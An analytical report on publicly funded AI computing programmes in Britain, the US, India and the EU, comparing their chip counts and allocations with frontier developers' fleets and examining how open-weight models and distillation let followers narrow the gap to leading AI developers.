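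| One team trains a model | Switzerland's Apertus | The universities and supercomputing centre behind it | The project's own researchers | Months | Anyone can download the model |

### Free time for researchers

Britain's AI Research Resource lends time on supercomputers in Bristol and Cambridge, measured in GPU-hours (one AI chip, or GPU, working for one hour). In the summer of 2026, a project could request between 50,000 and 1.4 million GPU-hours, according to the UK Government's *AI open access call* (2026). The call offered 8 million GPU-hours in all, enough for five of the largest projects or 160 of the smallest.

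Each applicant scored up to five rival proposals, and officials then made the awards, partly by lottery among the good proposals. Firms had to pay part of the cost, because computing time could cover at most 70 percent of the cost of a small firm's early research and 35 percent of the cost of a medium-sized firm's product development. The government can also pause a project if the machine is needed for urgent national work.

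First-time users can get up to 10,000 hours of computing time, to use within three months, according to UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*. Start-ups in the UK government's £500 million Sovereign AI fund can get up to a million hours each, according to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*.

The Bristol machine, Isambard-AI, has 5,444 H100-class chips. Isambard-AI and Cambridge's smaller Dawn made up a £300 million first phase, and the government has promised another £1 billion to expand total computing capacity twentyfold by 2030 (UK Government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025)). A separate £36 million was meant to make Cambridge's capacity six times larger by spring 2026 (University of Cambridge's *Government funding boost for Cambridge supercomputer*).

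The American equivalent, the National AI Research Resource, connects researchers with federal supercomputers and with help from companies such as Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft. It owns no large machine itself. NSF, the US science agency that runs it, counts over 800 research projects since the pilot began in January 2024. The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, according to GovExec (2026), but NSF is now making the resource permanent. Bruch (2026) reports that the San Diego Supercomputer Center will get $35 million over five years to run it.

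That money pays for a portal, training and staff, not for chips. In 2023 a federal task force recommended $2.6 billion over six years, most of it for computers and other resources.

### Cheaper computing for firms

India's government buys few chips itself. Private cloud companies bid to offer each type of chip at the lowest hourly price, and approved users rent them through a government portal. The state normally pays 40 percent of the bill. It pays the whole bill for the teams it has chosen to build large general-purpose models, according to Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups*.

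The Press Information Bureau's *India's Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs* (2025) lists a lowest bid of 153 rupees, or roughly $1.60, an hour for an H100. A user with the normal subsidy would pay about 92 rupees an hour. The 65 rupees that ministers often quote is closer to the price of weaker chips.

The number of chips on the government's list is much larger than the number in use:

- In June 2025 companies had installed about 17,300 of the 34,333 chips that the government had approved, according to Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt’s IndiaAI Mission*.
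- In February 2026 the list had 38,000 chips, and the technology minister said that 20,000 more would arrive within a week (Republic World's *India to Add 20,000 GPUs in a Week* (2026)).
- By June the list had just over 45,000, as Financial Express' *Inside India’s Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance* (2026) reports.
- Users were running only 7,418 of 33,099 committed chips, according to a letter from the programme to its suppliers. The Economic Times reported the letter, and veda.ng, a personal site that tracks the programme, relays the figures.

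The research firm Rhodium Group also says that nearly 80 percent of the chips are idle, but its figure may come from the same letter. Rhodium says demand for Indian data centres is weak because India's big IT companies prefer global clouds, few start-ups train models, most AI products that Indians use come from abroad, and investors put little money into local developers.

The programme's terms may also discourage people from using it. One consultant told Singh (*India's AI compute race*, 2026) that a seven-day cap on leases made it risky to adapt a model. In response to the weak demand, the government plans to let suppliers sell computing abroad at commercial prices. It will also buy five years of time on the next 10,000 chips itself and distribute it, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026).

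The India AI Mission has a five-year budget of 10,372 crore rupees (roughly $1.1 billion), with 44 percent for computing. By February 2026 it had received only 3.9 percent of the total budget. It had supported 237 projects by August. A breakdown from March lists 78 projects by government bodies, 46 by start-ups and small firms, and 27 by researchers (News On AIR's *Total of 190 projects have been approved under India AI Mission* (2026)).

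The Indian state of Gujarat started its own scheme in September. A state company manages shared chips for government departments, public institutions and selected start-ups, according to IANS's *Gujarat rolls out state-wide GPU framework to support AI projects* (2026). The scheme should help departments use AI, but it isn't meant to produce a frontier developer.

The European Union runs 19 "AI factories", which give start-ups and small firms free support linked to its public supercomputers. It now wants up to seven much larger gigafactories. Groups of companies would build and run them, while the EU and national governments would promise to buy computing time, which should make it easier to borrow the rest of the money. According to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), the plan is expected to attract more than €20 billion of private investment.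 eWeek's *EU Launches €10B Public Funding Push for Seven AI Gigafactories* puts the public share at €10 billion.

No AI gigafactory has been built yet. Bids for the first group were due on 12 November 2026, but the organisers moved the deadline to 4 February 2027 because some countries had not finished their budgets (EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026)). The winners would have 18 months to start operating, so late 2028 is a realistic opening date. Most of the public money would come from an EU budget that doesn't start until 2028.

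### Public and private fleets compared

A chip's value in H100-equivalents is its peak speed at the usual AI arithmetic divided by the H100's, which is about 0.99 petaflops (a petaflop is a million billion operations a second). The Nvidia GH200, which Isambard-AI and several other public machines use, contains an H100-class processor and counts as one. Cambridge's Dawn has about 1,000 Intel chips that count as 0.84 each.

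| Programme | Basis for the estimate | H100-equivalents | Share of OpenAI's fleet, end of 2025 | Announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US research resource | About 3.8 exaflops at launch in 2024 ÷ 0.99 petaflops | 3,800 | 0.2% | No target |
| Britain | 5,444 + 6 × 860 at Cambridge | 10,600 | 0.6% | About 126,000 by 2030 |
| Switzerland's Alps | About 10,750 GH200 chips | 10,750 | 0.6% | No target |
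| Europe's largest, JUPITER | About 24,000 GH200 chips | 24,000 | 1.4% | 1.3–1.7 million in seven gigafactories |
| IndiaAI | 45,000 listed chips, 77–100% of H100 class | 35,000–45,000 | 2.0–2.6% | 100,000 chips |

Together these come to about 90,000 H100-equivalents, or 5 percent of the 1.74 million that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI was using. Given the uncertainty in that estimate, the share could be from 4 to 7 percent.

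Some of the public figures are also rough. The American figure is nearly three years old and probably too low. The British figure includes Cambridge's expansion, which may not be finished. The Indian range includes idle chips and is based on the assumption that later purchases resemble the first round, in which 77 percent of the chips were H100s or H200s. The table also omits Europe's smaller and older machines, which might add another 15,000.

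The estimate for gigafactories is based on the rule that each must have at least three to four times as many advanced chips as the best AI factory. If that factory is JUPITER, seven gigafactories would have 500,000 to 670,000 chips. If these are Nvidia Blackwell chips, which count as about 2.5 H100s each, they would be equivalent to 1.3 to 1.7 million H100s.

That is close to OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025, but Europe wouldn't have it until late 2028. OpenAI's fleet has recently quadrupled each year. Even if it only doubled each year, it would reach about 14 million by then.

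### One allocation and one frontier training run

A public programme with few chips could still matter if it gave most of them to one developer. An H100 typically achieves about 40 percent of its peak speed in a large training run, so one GPU-hour provides:

0.4 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600 ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations

Training xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations by outside estimates. That would take about 350 million GPU-hours.

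| Allocation to one user | GPU-hours | How many would equal Grok 4's training |
|---|---|---|
| British first-time user | 10,000 | 35,000 |
| British state-backed start-up | 1 million | 350 |
| Largest British open-access project | 1.4 million | 250 |
| India's Sarvam AI (reported) | 18 million | 20 |

The largest of these went to Sarvam, an Indian start-up that reportedly got 4,096 H100s for six months. Running them continuously for that long would exceed the official total of 9.3 million hours for all of the mission's projects by the end of July 2026. The total may leave out the special awards for large models, or Sarvam may have used less than it was promised.

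Developers don't publish the cost of their training runs, so the estimate for Grok 4 could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Even if Grok 4 took only half as much as estimated, Sarvam's award would be a tenth of that amount. The newest frontier models probably took more than Grok 4, which would make the gap wider.

Britain would need about seven years to repeat a run of this size on Isambard-AI, even if it used the whole machine for nothing else. A developer with a million H100s would need about two weeks.

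### What public computers have produced

BLOOM, one of the first large open models, was trained on a French public supercomputer in 2022, in a project involving over a thousand researchers. Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology and its national supercomputing centre released Apertus in September 2025. In November 2026 the Indian government presented EKA-1, which Socket AI built with the mission's support.

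| Model | Released | Operations used in training | Largest known run at the time | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | July 2022 | 4 × 10²³ | 2.5 × 10²⁴ (Google's PaLM) | 6 times |
| Apertus 70B | September 2025 | 6.7 × 10²⁴ | 5 × 10²⁶ (Grok 4) | 75 times |
| EKA-1 | November 2026 | About 1.2 × 10²⁴ | At least 5 × 10²⁶ | Over 400 times |

The EKA-1 figure uses the usual rule of thumb, which multiplies six by the model's 26 billion parameters and its 7.5 trillion training tokens. It would be lower if the model used only some of its parameters for each token. The three projects had different aims and budgets, so they don't form a trend, but none kept up with the growth of private training runs.

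Training Apertus took about 6 million GPU-hours. In its developers' own tests, the base model matched Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, then 14 months old, on general language understanding. The finished chat version scored about 70 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, compared with the 86 percent GPT-4 had scored two and a half years earlier.

Scores like these somewhat understate the value of Apertus. Its developers covered over a thousand languages and left out websites that had asked AI companies not to use their pages. They also published the training code and the means to rebuild the training data, which no frontier developer does. Scientists can therefore trace how Apertus came to produce a false claim, which they can't do with ChatGPT.

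Some of India's state-backed models beat leading frontier models on tests in Indian languages, especially at reading documents, according to Construction World's *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Tools Courses and Compute Capacity*. This is plausible, since frontier developers have less reason to work on those languages, but the claim comes from the programme itself and the tests suit its models.

There is less evidence on how much public computing helps research and new firms. Project counts, such as the American 800, don't show what the researchers would have done without the computing time. In a 2010 study of an older version of the question, Amy Apon and colleagues found that American universities with a machine on the list of the world's 500 fastest computers published more and won more federal research money, but that the advantage faded quickly as the machine aged. Better universities are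 also more likely to buy a supercomputer, and the study's statistical corrections may not have removed that effect.

No comparable study has established whether subsidised AI chips lead to more successful start-ups. Britain's awards are partly random, so researchers could eventually run such a study by comparing applicants of similar quality who won the draw with those who lost it.

### What public computing is good for

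The best argument for these programmes is that they support independent research. A university team doesn't need a million chips to test how a model behaves after different kinds of training. The largest British award is enough to train EKA-1 from scratch, with some computing hours left over. Without public machines, the team would have to ask an AI developer or a cloud company for help, and might hesitate to publish findings that embarrassed that company.

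Students also learn to run large computing jobs by using publicly funded machines. But the leading developers can outbid anyone for the best of these students, so a country that trains more researchers may mostly be supplying those companies with staff.

A public machine is more useful as a fallback supplier than its size suggests, because running a finished model takes far less computing power than training one. One copy of a large open model might need 16 chips, so Isambard-AI could run over 300 copies if a foreign supplier cut Britain off. That could keep some essential public services going, though not the whole economy.

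Public buying should also give governments some bargaining power. Officials say India's tender got prices much lower than anywhere else. But the suppliers then asked for permission to sell abroad at higher prices to stay profitable, so the low prices may not last. A government that buys a few thousand chips has even less influence over Nvidia, which can sell them all to someone else.

The main suppliers of public computing are the companies it might be expected to compete with. The European Commission signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure chips for the gigafactories. An Indian start-up trained two of the mission's new models on Google's cloud. The European AI Forum's *Ensuring European Sovereignty in the AI Gigafactory Selection Process* (2026), a letter on behalf of over 3,000 companies, supports the gigafactories on the grounds that they should make Europe less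 dependent on foreign technology. The data centres would be under European control, but their most important parts would still be designed by American companies and made in Taiwan.

Public supercomputers also become outdated quickly. Isambard-AI opened in 2025 with a type of chip that went on sale in 2022. Governments usually pay for a supercomputer once and use it for about five years, while frontier developers add new chips every quarter.

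How a programme divides its chips matters as much as how many it has. Hari Balaji of the consultancy EY told Singh that India should concentrate its subsidised chips on a few deserving users, because scale matters so much for frontier models. That would help Sarvam but leave fewer chips for hundreds of small projects, which public computing currently supports best. Omprakash Subbarao of the Indian Institute of Science's research arm would instead start with small, easily obtained awards to researchers and give start-ups more as they show results.

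### The cost of a public frontier developer

A government could copy the leaders by building a one-gigawatt data centre, which costs about $38 billion. Suppose $25 billion of that goes on servers that last four years and $13 billion on buildings and equipment that last 15, with another $1.5 billion a year for electricity and staff. The yearly cost is:

$25 billion ÷ 4 + $13 billion ÷ 15 + $1.5 billion ≈ $8.6 billion

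One gigawatt is about half of what OpenAI used at the end of 2025, so a public site of that size would be a serious competitor, but only briefly. OpenAI's computing power per watt rose by about a third a year between 2023 and 2025. If the public site improved at that rate but stayed at one gigawatt, and OpenAI quadrupled its computing power again, the site would go from having half of OpenAI's computing power to about a sixth in one year.

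Keeping up would therefore require a budget that grows with the leaders'. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. A public developer with a quarter of that, or $12.5 billion, would be roughly a year behind in computing power. To keep the same position relative to the leaders the year after, it would need $37.5 billion if their spending tripled, or about $19 billion if it grew by half.

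No single European country is likely to pay that, but a group of them could. Eighteen EU countries have already agreed to buy gigafactory time together, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November*. Their plan includes €10 billion of public money over eight years, or €1.25 billion a year. A public frontier developer would need about nine times as much each year, which is roughly eight times the yearly budget of CERN, the particle-physics laboratory that European countries share.

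They would also have to dedicate the chips to one team. A single gigafactory with 240,000 H100-equivalents could repeat Grok 4's training in about two months, but at least three years later. If the computing used in frontier training runs keeps growing about fourfold a year, a run in late 2028 would need over 60 times as much as Grok 4's. All seven sites working together might then take more than a year, and each of the seven host countries would have to give up its own projects.

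Unlike a private newcomer, a state-backed developer doesn't have to break even, so it could survive in a market with no room for another private firm. Airbus also relied on public money for decades, but an aircraft design sells for 20 years or more, whereas a frontier model is out of date within months. Governments would have to keep approving larger budgets without the revenue that pays for the leading firms' next models.

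A slowdown in private spending would do the most to make public funding more effective. If the leading firms' budgets stopped growing, $12.5 billion a year would be enough to stay about a year behind them, and a public machine would remain useful for longer. While chips are scarce, however, much of the extra public money would only divert chips from other buyers, probably starting with smaller private developers.

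## Entry through openly released models and imitation

AI capability also spreads without market-opening reform. Developers read one another's papers, hire one another's staff and train their models on the outputs of one another's models. Some publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and adapt.

Anyone who credits a reform with lower concentration therefore has to rule out imitation as the cause. *赢家通吃，还是百花齐放？* (防冷涂的腊, 2026), an essay by a pseudonymous Chinese writer, reports that the quality-adjusted price of text models fell by nearly 80 percent between January 2024 and April 2026, or roughly by half each year. The EU's right to switch cloud providers began during this period, but it could hardly have caused a fall that was already well under way.

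The same essay reports how visits to chatbot websites shifted in a year:

| Chatbot | Share of visits, May 2025 | Share of visits, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 76.4% | 52.7% |
| Gemini | 8.9% | 27.3% |
| Claude | 1.6% | 8.9% |
| All others | 13.1% | 11.1% |

The three named chatbots contributed about 5,900 points to the HHI in 2025 and 3,600 in 2026. Concentration fell, but the gains went to Google and Anthropic while everyone else's combined share shrank, so open-weight models don't explain the fall. They may matter more among businesses that build AI into their own software, which these figures don't cover.

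### How a follower catches up

A follower first has to learn which methods work. *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation*, an Interconnects newsletter article by a researcher who has built open models, traces how one method spread. Researchers published a model design called Gated Delta Networks in late 2024, and by mid-2026 Moonshot and Alibaba were using related designs in their largest models.

Developers can sometimes reproduce a capability just from knowing that it is possible. OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, in 2024, and several developers built their own reasoning models within months. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) also describes a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release.

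The follower can then reach the same level with less computing power. Epoch AI publishes training estimates and capabilities-index scores for many models, which allow these comparisons:

| Closed model | Open-weight model at a similar or higher level | Delay | Index scores | Closed model's training compute, as a multiple of the open model's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 21 months | 126.0 and 133.1 | 6 |
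| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | DeepSeek-R1, updated (May 2025) | 3 months | 142.0 and 142.2 | 8 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | 6 months | 150.0 and 148.2 | 11 |

The multiples are rough, because the closed developers don't publish their training compute and Epoch AI calls its GPT-5 figure speculative. The multiples also leave out the compute used for experiments before a training run.

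Distillation saves more work, because the follower can train on a stronger model's answers. DeepSeek openly used answers from its own R1 model to train smaller models that Alibaba had published.

| Model | Parameters used for each token | Score on AIME, a mathematics competition | Score on GPQA, a set of hard science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, large | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
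| Distilled, medium | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, small | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

The large copy kept most of R1's skill, while the smallest lost more than half of it on both tests. Epoch AI says about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1. At an illustrative price of $20 per million tokens, those tokens would cost $80,000. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, may have collected 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude, which would cost $2 million at the same price.

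DeepSeek's experiment also shows how a firm can build on another developer's open-weight model. DeepSeek started from Alibaba's published parameters, so it didn't have to train the smaller models from scratch. A law firm or a software company can likewise adapt an open model using its own documents and tasks. But such a firm depends on other developers for its starting point, and it may have to repeat the work when a better open model comes out.

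### Whether copying can make up for less compute

In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai (also called Zhipu) combined. Epoch AI points out that a method narrows such a gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader. Published research doesn't clearly help followers more, because the leaders read it too and have more chips to test it on. Distillation does help followers more, because the leader has no stronger model to copy. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation lets followers manage with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less.

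A simple calculation shows what such a saving is worth in time. Let G be the leader's compute divided by the follower's, s the number of times less compute the follower needs because it can copy, and g the yearly growth of the leader's compute. If compute is all that separates the two firms, the follower's lag in years is:

lag = ln(G/s) ÷ ln(g)

If the leader has ten times the follower's compute and quadruples its own every year, the follower lags by 20 months without copying. The lag drops to 8 months if copying cuts the compute the follower needs by a factor of four, and to a little over 4 months with a factor of six. The lags researchers have measured are therefore about what one would expect if copying reduces compute needs severalfold.

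Copying also takes time. Even if a follower understood a new model on the day of its release, it would need perhaps three months to train its own, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime. To overtake the leader, a follower needs better ideas of its own or more compute.

Knowing the target makes the work cheaper. Interconnects suggests that Chinese developers spend less partly because they concentrate on catching up, while American developers pay to attempt large advances with uncertain results. Moonshot also says that better design and training made its Kimi K3 model about 2.5 times as efficient as the previous generation.

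### How far behind the open models are

Epoch AI estimated how far open-weight models lagged behind the best models of any kind on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The average lag was four months.

This test favors the open models. Because scores are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results. It counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of the samples. When Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher score, the lag was six months. The average gap was 8 points, which is nearly seven months of progress at the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year.

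The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured the lag only for hacking skills. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes two tests from mid-2026. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind.

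Other researchers have used different tests. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) compared scores on an index from the firm Artificial Analysis. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists more recent results for cyber skills and for understanding photographs of furniture assembly.

| Test | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's capabilities index | January 2023 to October 2025 | about 3 months |
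| Epoch AI's capabilities index | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| Artificial Analysis index | June 2026 | 3.4 months |
| AISI's cyber tests | Open models from January to September 2025 | 6–10 months |
| AISI's cyber tests | Mid-2026 | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI's cyber index | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Furniture assembly | September 2026 | about 7 months |

These results don't show a clear trend. The lag grew slightly on one of Epoch AI's measures and shrank on AISI's, and the tests differ too much for a difference of a month or two to mean anything.

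The true gap may be larger, because developers can tune a model to do well on public tests. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that the gap is almost twice as large on private tests as on public ones. It adds that private testers often run Chinese models through outside hosts, which may worsen the models' performance.

A follower four months behind also won't necessarily reach today's frontier in four months. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* distinguishes how long ago the leader was at the follower's level from how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. Suppose the follower is 7 points behind and the leader gains 14 points a year. The leader was at the follower's level six months ago, but if the follower gains only 10 points a year, it will need more than eight months to reach the leader's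 present level.

### This year's open-weight models

Moonshot released three strong models in the first seven months of 2026. The table compares them and Z.ai's GLM-5 with the best closed model at the time, using Epoch AI's capabilities index.

| Release | Open-weight model | Score | Best closed model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 January | Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 | 148.2 | GPT-5.2 Pro, 154.2 | 6.0 |
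| 11 February | Z.ai's GLM-5 | 146.6 | GPT-5.3 Codex, 155.9 | 9.3 |
| 20 April | Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 | 151.6 | GPT-5.4 Pro, 157.7 | 6.1 |
| 16 July | Moonshot's Kimi K3 | 157.3 | Claude Fable 5, 162.5 | 5.2 |

The last row comes from a later edition of the index, in which GPT-5.5 Pro scored about two points higher than in the earlier one, so the gaps are easier to compare than the scores. Moonshot opened Kimi K3 to customers on 16 July and promised to publish its parameters on 27 July.

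None of these models took the lead, so they mostly spread capabilities that the frontier had reached a few months earlier. Kimi K3 is the best evidence that such models can do more than this, because it scored higher than the best models from Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding and other long tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. They contrast these two models with DeepSeek's R1, which caused a sensation in January 2025 but which they say nobody used for valuable work.

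Newer American firms have had less success. Thinking Machines Lab released its first model, Inkling, in 2026, and Interconnects describes it as strong but not at Kimi K3's level.

### Who uses them

Chinese open-weight models drew about 66 percent of activity on OpenRouter in July 2026, according to Akimitsu. OpenRouter offers many models side by side, so this share shows what people choose when switching is easy. But Epoch AI notes that most people who use Claude probably don't go through OpenRouter. The figure also leaves out companies that run open models on their own machines.

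OpenRouter ranks models by tokens, and a model's share of tokens can differ greatly from its share of spending. If the Chinese models cost a tenth as much per token as the others, a 66 percent share of tokens would amount to only 16 percent of spending.

Price is a large part of their appeal. The head of Kong, a software company, told Axios (*AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, 2026) that use of open-weight models had surged because the flagship models were "too expensive". AISI compared pairs of models by their cost on tasks that both solved every time. DeepSeek's V4-Pro cost $0.28 a task and Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much. GLM-5.2, which was closer to the frontier, cost $6.12, compared with $15.17 for Claude Opus 4.6.

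Cheap open models help buyers and firms that build applications. But they can hurt new model developers, who have to persuade customers to pay for a model no better than one they can download for free.

### What a lead of a few months is worth

Suppose customers pay extra for a leading model for six months, until something clearly better replaces it. If an open model matches it after four months, the leader has faced no competition from open models for two-thirds of that time. In practice, other leading developers usually overtake the leader sooner, since the median time at the top of the capabilities index is about seven weeks.

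Leading developers can also use their best models before anyone else can. If a developer uses a model internally for two months before releasing it, a rival that matches it four months after release is six months behind. Epoch AI judged in April 2026 that using AI to speed up research gave the leaders a noticeable but not decisive advantage, and expected the advantage to grow.

The lag can be longer for the most valuable or dangerous skills. Some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI has seen came in April 2026, from Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and AISI warns that its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will make similar jumps. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. In May, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put China 6 to 12 months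 behind in the most dangerous cyber skills. Kimi K3's strong results ten weeks later, which Axios contrasts with his estimate, were on other kinds of test. Epoch AI's October estimate of 6 to 7 months is within his range.

Followers also depend on other companies choosing to publish their models. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg argued in 2024 that open models were the way forward, but in April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark without publishing its parameters. Alibaba kept its largest models closed for years, then announced in July that it would publish one. OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, two days before it released GPT-5, which scored 9 points higher and which it kept closed.

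Interconnects explains that Chinese developers first published their models to win users, attention and feedback, especially in America. Those reasons will weaken if the developers find enough paying customers. But President Xi Jinping publicly committed China to open-source AI in July, which may make it awkward for Chinese firms to stop publishing them.

Once a developer has published a model's parameters, it cannot recall them if people misuse the model.

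Running a free model still requires expensive chips. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which at one byte each would alone fill the memory of 35 H100 chips. Even its developer, Moonshot, had to pause new subscriptions after the launch because of demand. Smaller models later reduce the need for such hardware in part. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models that run on a home computer's graphics card match the performance of frontier models within about a year.

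Open models could also slow the leaders down. When customers have a cheap alternative, closed developers earn less on each sale and have less to spend on the next model, and investors may value them less. Interconnects expects this effect to be real but too weak to stop OpenAI and Anthropic from becoming some of the world's most valuable companies.

### Moves against distillation

Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's answers. Google has complained too, and one actor allegedly sent its Gemini model more than 100,000 prompts to find out how it reasons, according to Fast Company Middle East. At 8,000 tokens per answer, 100,000 prompts would yield 0.8 billion tokens, a fifth of the amount needed to distil R1.

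Developers can close suspicious accounts, hide a model's reasoning or restrict who may use the model. Each measure has a drawback, because an honest customer who sends millions of requests can look much like a copier, and many customers want to see how a model reached its answer.

American officials discussed going further in 2025 by restricting Chinese models themselves, according to Interconnects, which quotes Axios. They considered putting several Chinese developers on a trade blacklist and making American companies that host Chinese models liable for security breaches. Such rules would take cheap models away from American start-ups and would not stop anyone in China from copying Claude.

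Nobody has measured how much efforts to block distillation have slowed new firms. The effect depends on how much followers rely on distillation, and informed observers disagree about that. Epoch AI finds it the most convincing explanation for how firms with few chips keep up. According to Interconnects, it played at most a fairly small part in Kimi K3, because Moonshot solved many of the same engineering problems as the leaders. If Interconnects is right, even a perfect block would do little. If copying does save followers a factor of six and a block cut that to three, the formula above would put them about ten months behind instead of four. In Sutton's theory, slower copying also leaves room for fewer leading firms.

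### Four possible markets

In *Who Wins AI?*, Gahntz (2026) describes how the market might develop, depending on how much money it takes to build a competitive model and how easily one model can replace another. Gahntz advises the Economic Democracy Fund, is a fellow at Mozilla, and wants a less concentrated industry.

| | Building a competitive model is cheap | Building a competitive model is expensive |
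|---|---|---|
| Models are interchangeable | "Generic AI": many developers catch up, and profits move to applications | "Brent Crude AI": a few rich developers sell nearly identical models, and profits go to the owners of infrastructure |
| Models are not interchangeable | "Specialized Frontiers": different firms lead in different fields, helped by their own data | "Big AI": a few very large developers keep the frontier and its profits |

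Under Generic AI, buyers would have plenty of choice and many firms could build a leading model. Under Brent Crude AI, buyers would get low prices, but becoming a developer would be no easier. Gahntz expects chip and computing companies to do well in all four scenarios.

Developing frontier AI currently appears to be expensive. OpenAI expects its data centres to reach a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. At $38 billion a gigawatt, 12 gigawatts would cost about $456 billion. Moonshot, the main counterexample, got close to the frontier with far less money but has not taken the lead.

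It is less clear how interchangeable models are. In *Up the Stack*, Narayanan and Kapur describe today's models as largely undifferentiated and easy to switch between, and expect competition to push prices down towards running costs. The shift in chatbot traffic supports their claim that switching is easy. But Anthropic charges far more than its running costs, which suggests that customers don't see its models as interchangeable with cheaper ones, though the chip shortage may instead be keeping prices high.

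Each description probably fits part of the market. Routine work, which many models can do well enough, looks like Brent Crude AI. Long and difficult tasks, where customers still pay much more for the best model, are closer to Big AI.

Narayanan and Kapur expect developers to escape falling prices by building their models into companies' everyday software and making it costly to switch. A follower could then match the best model and still win few large customers.
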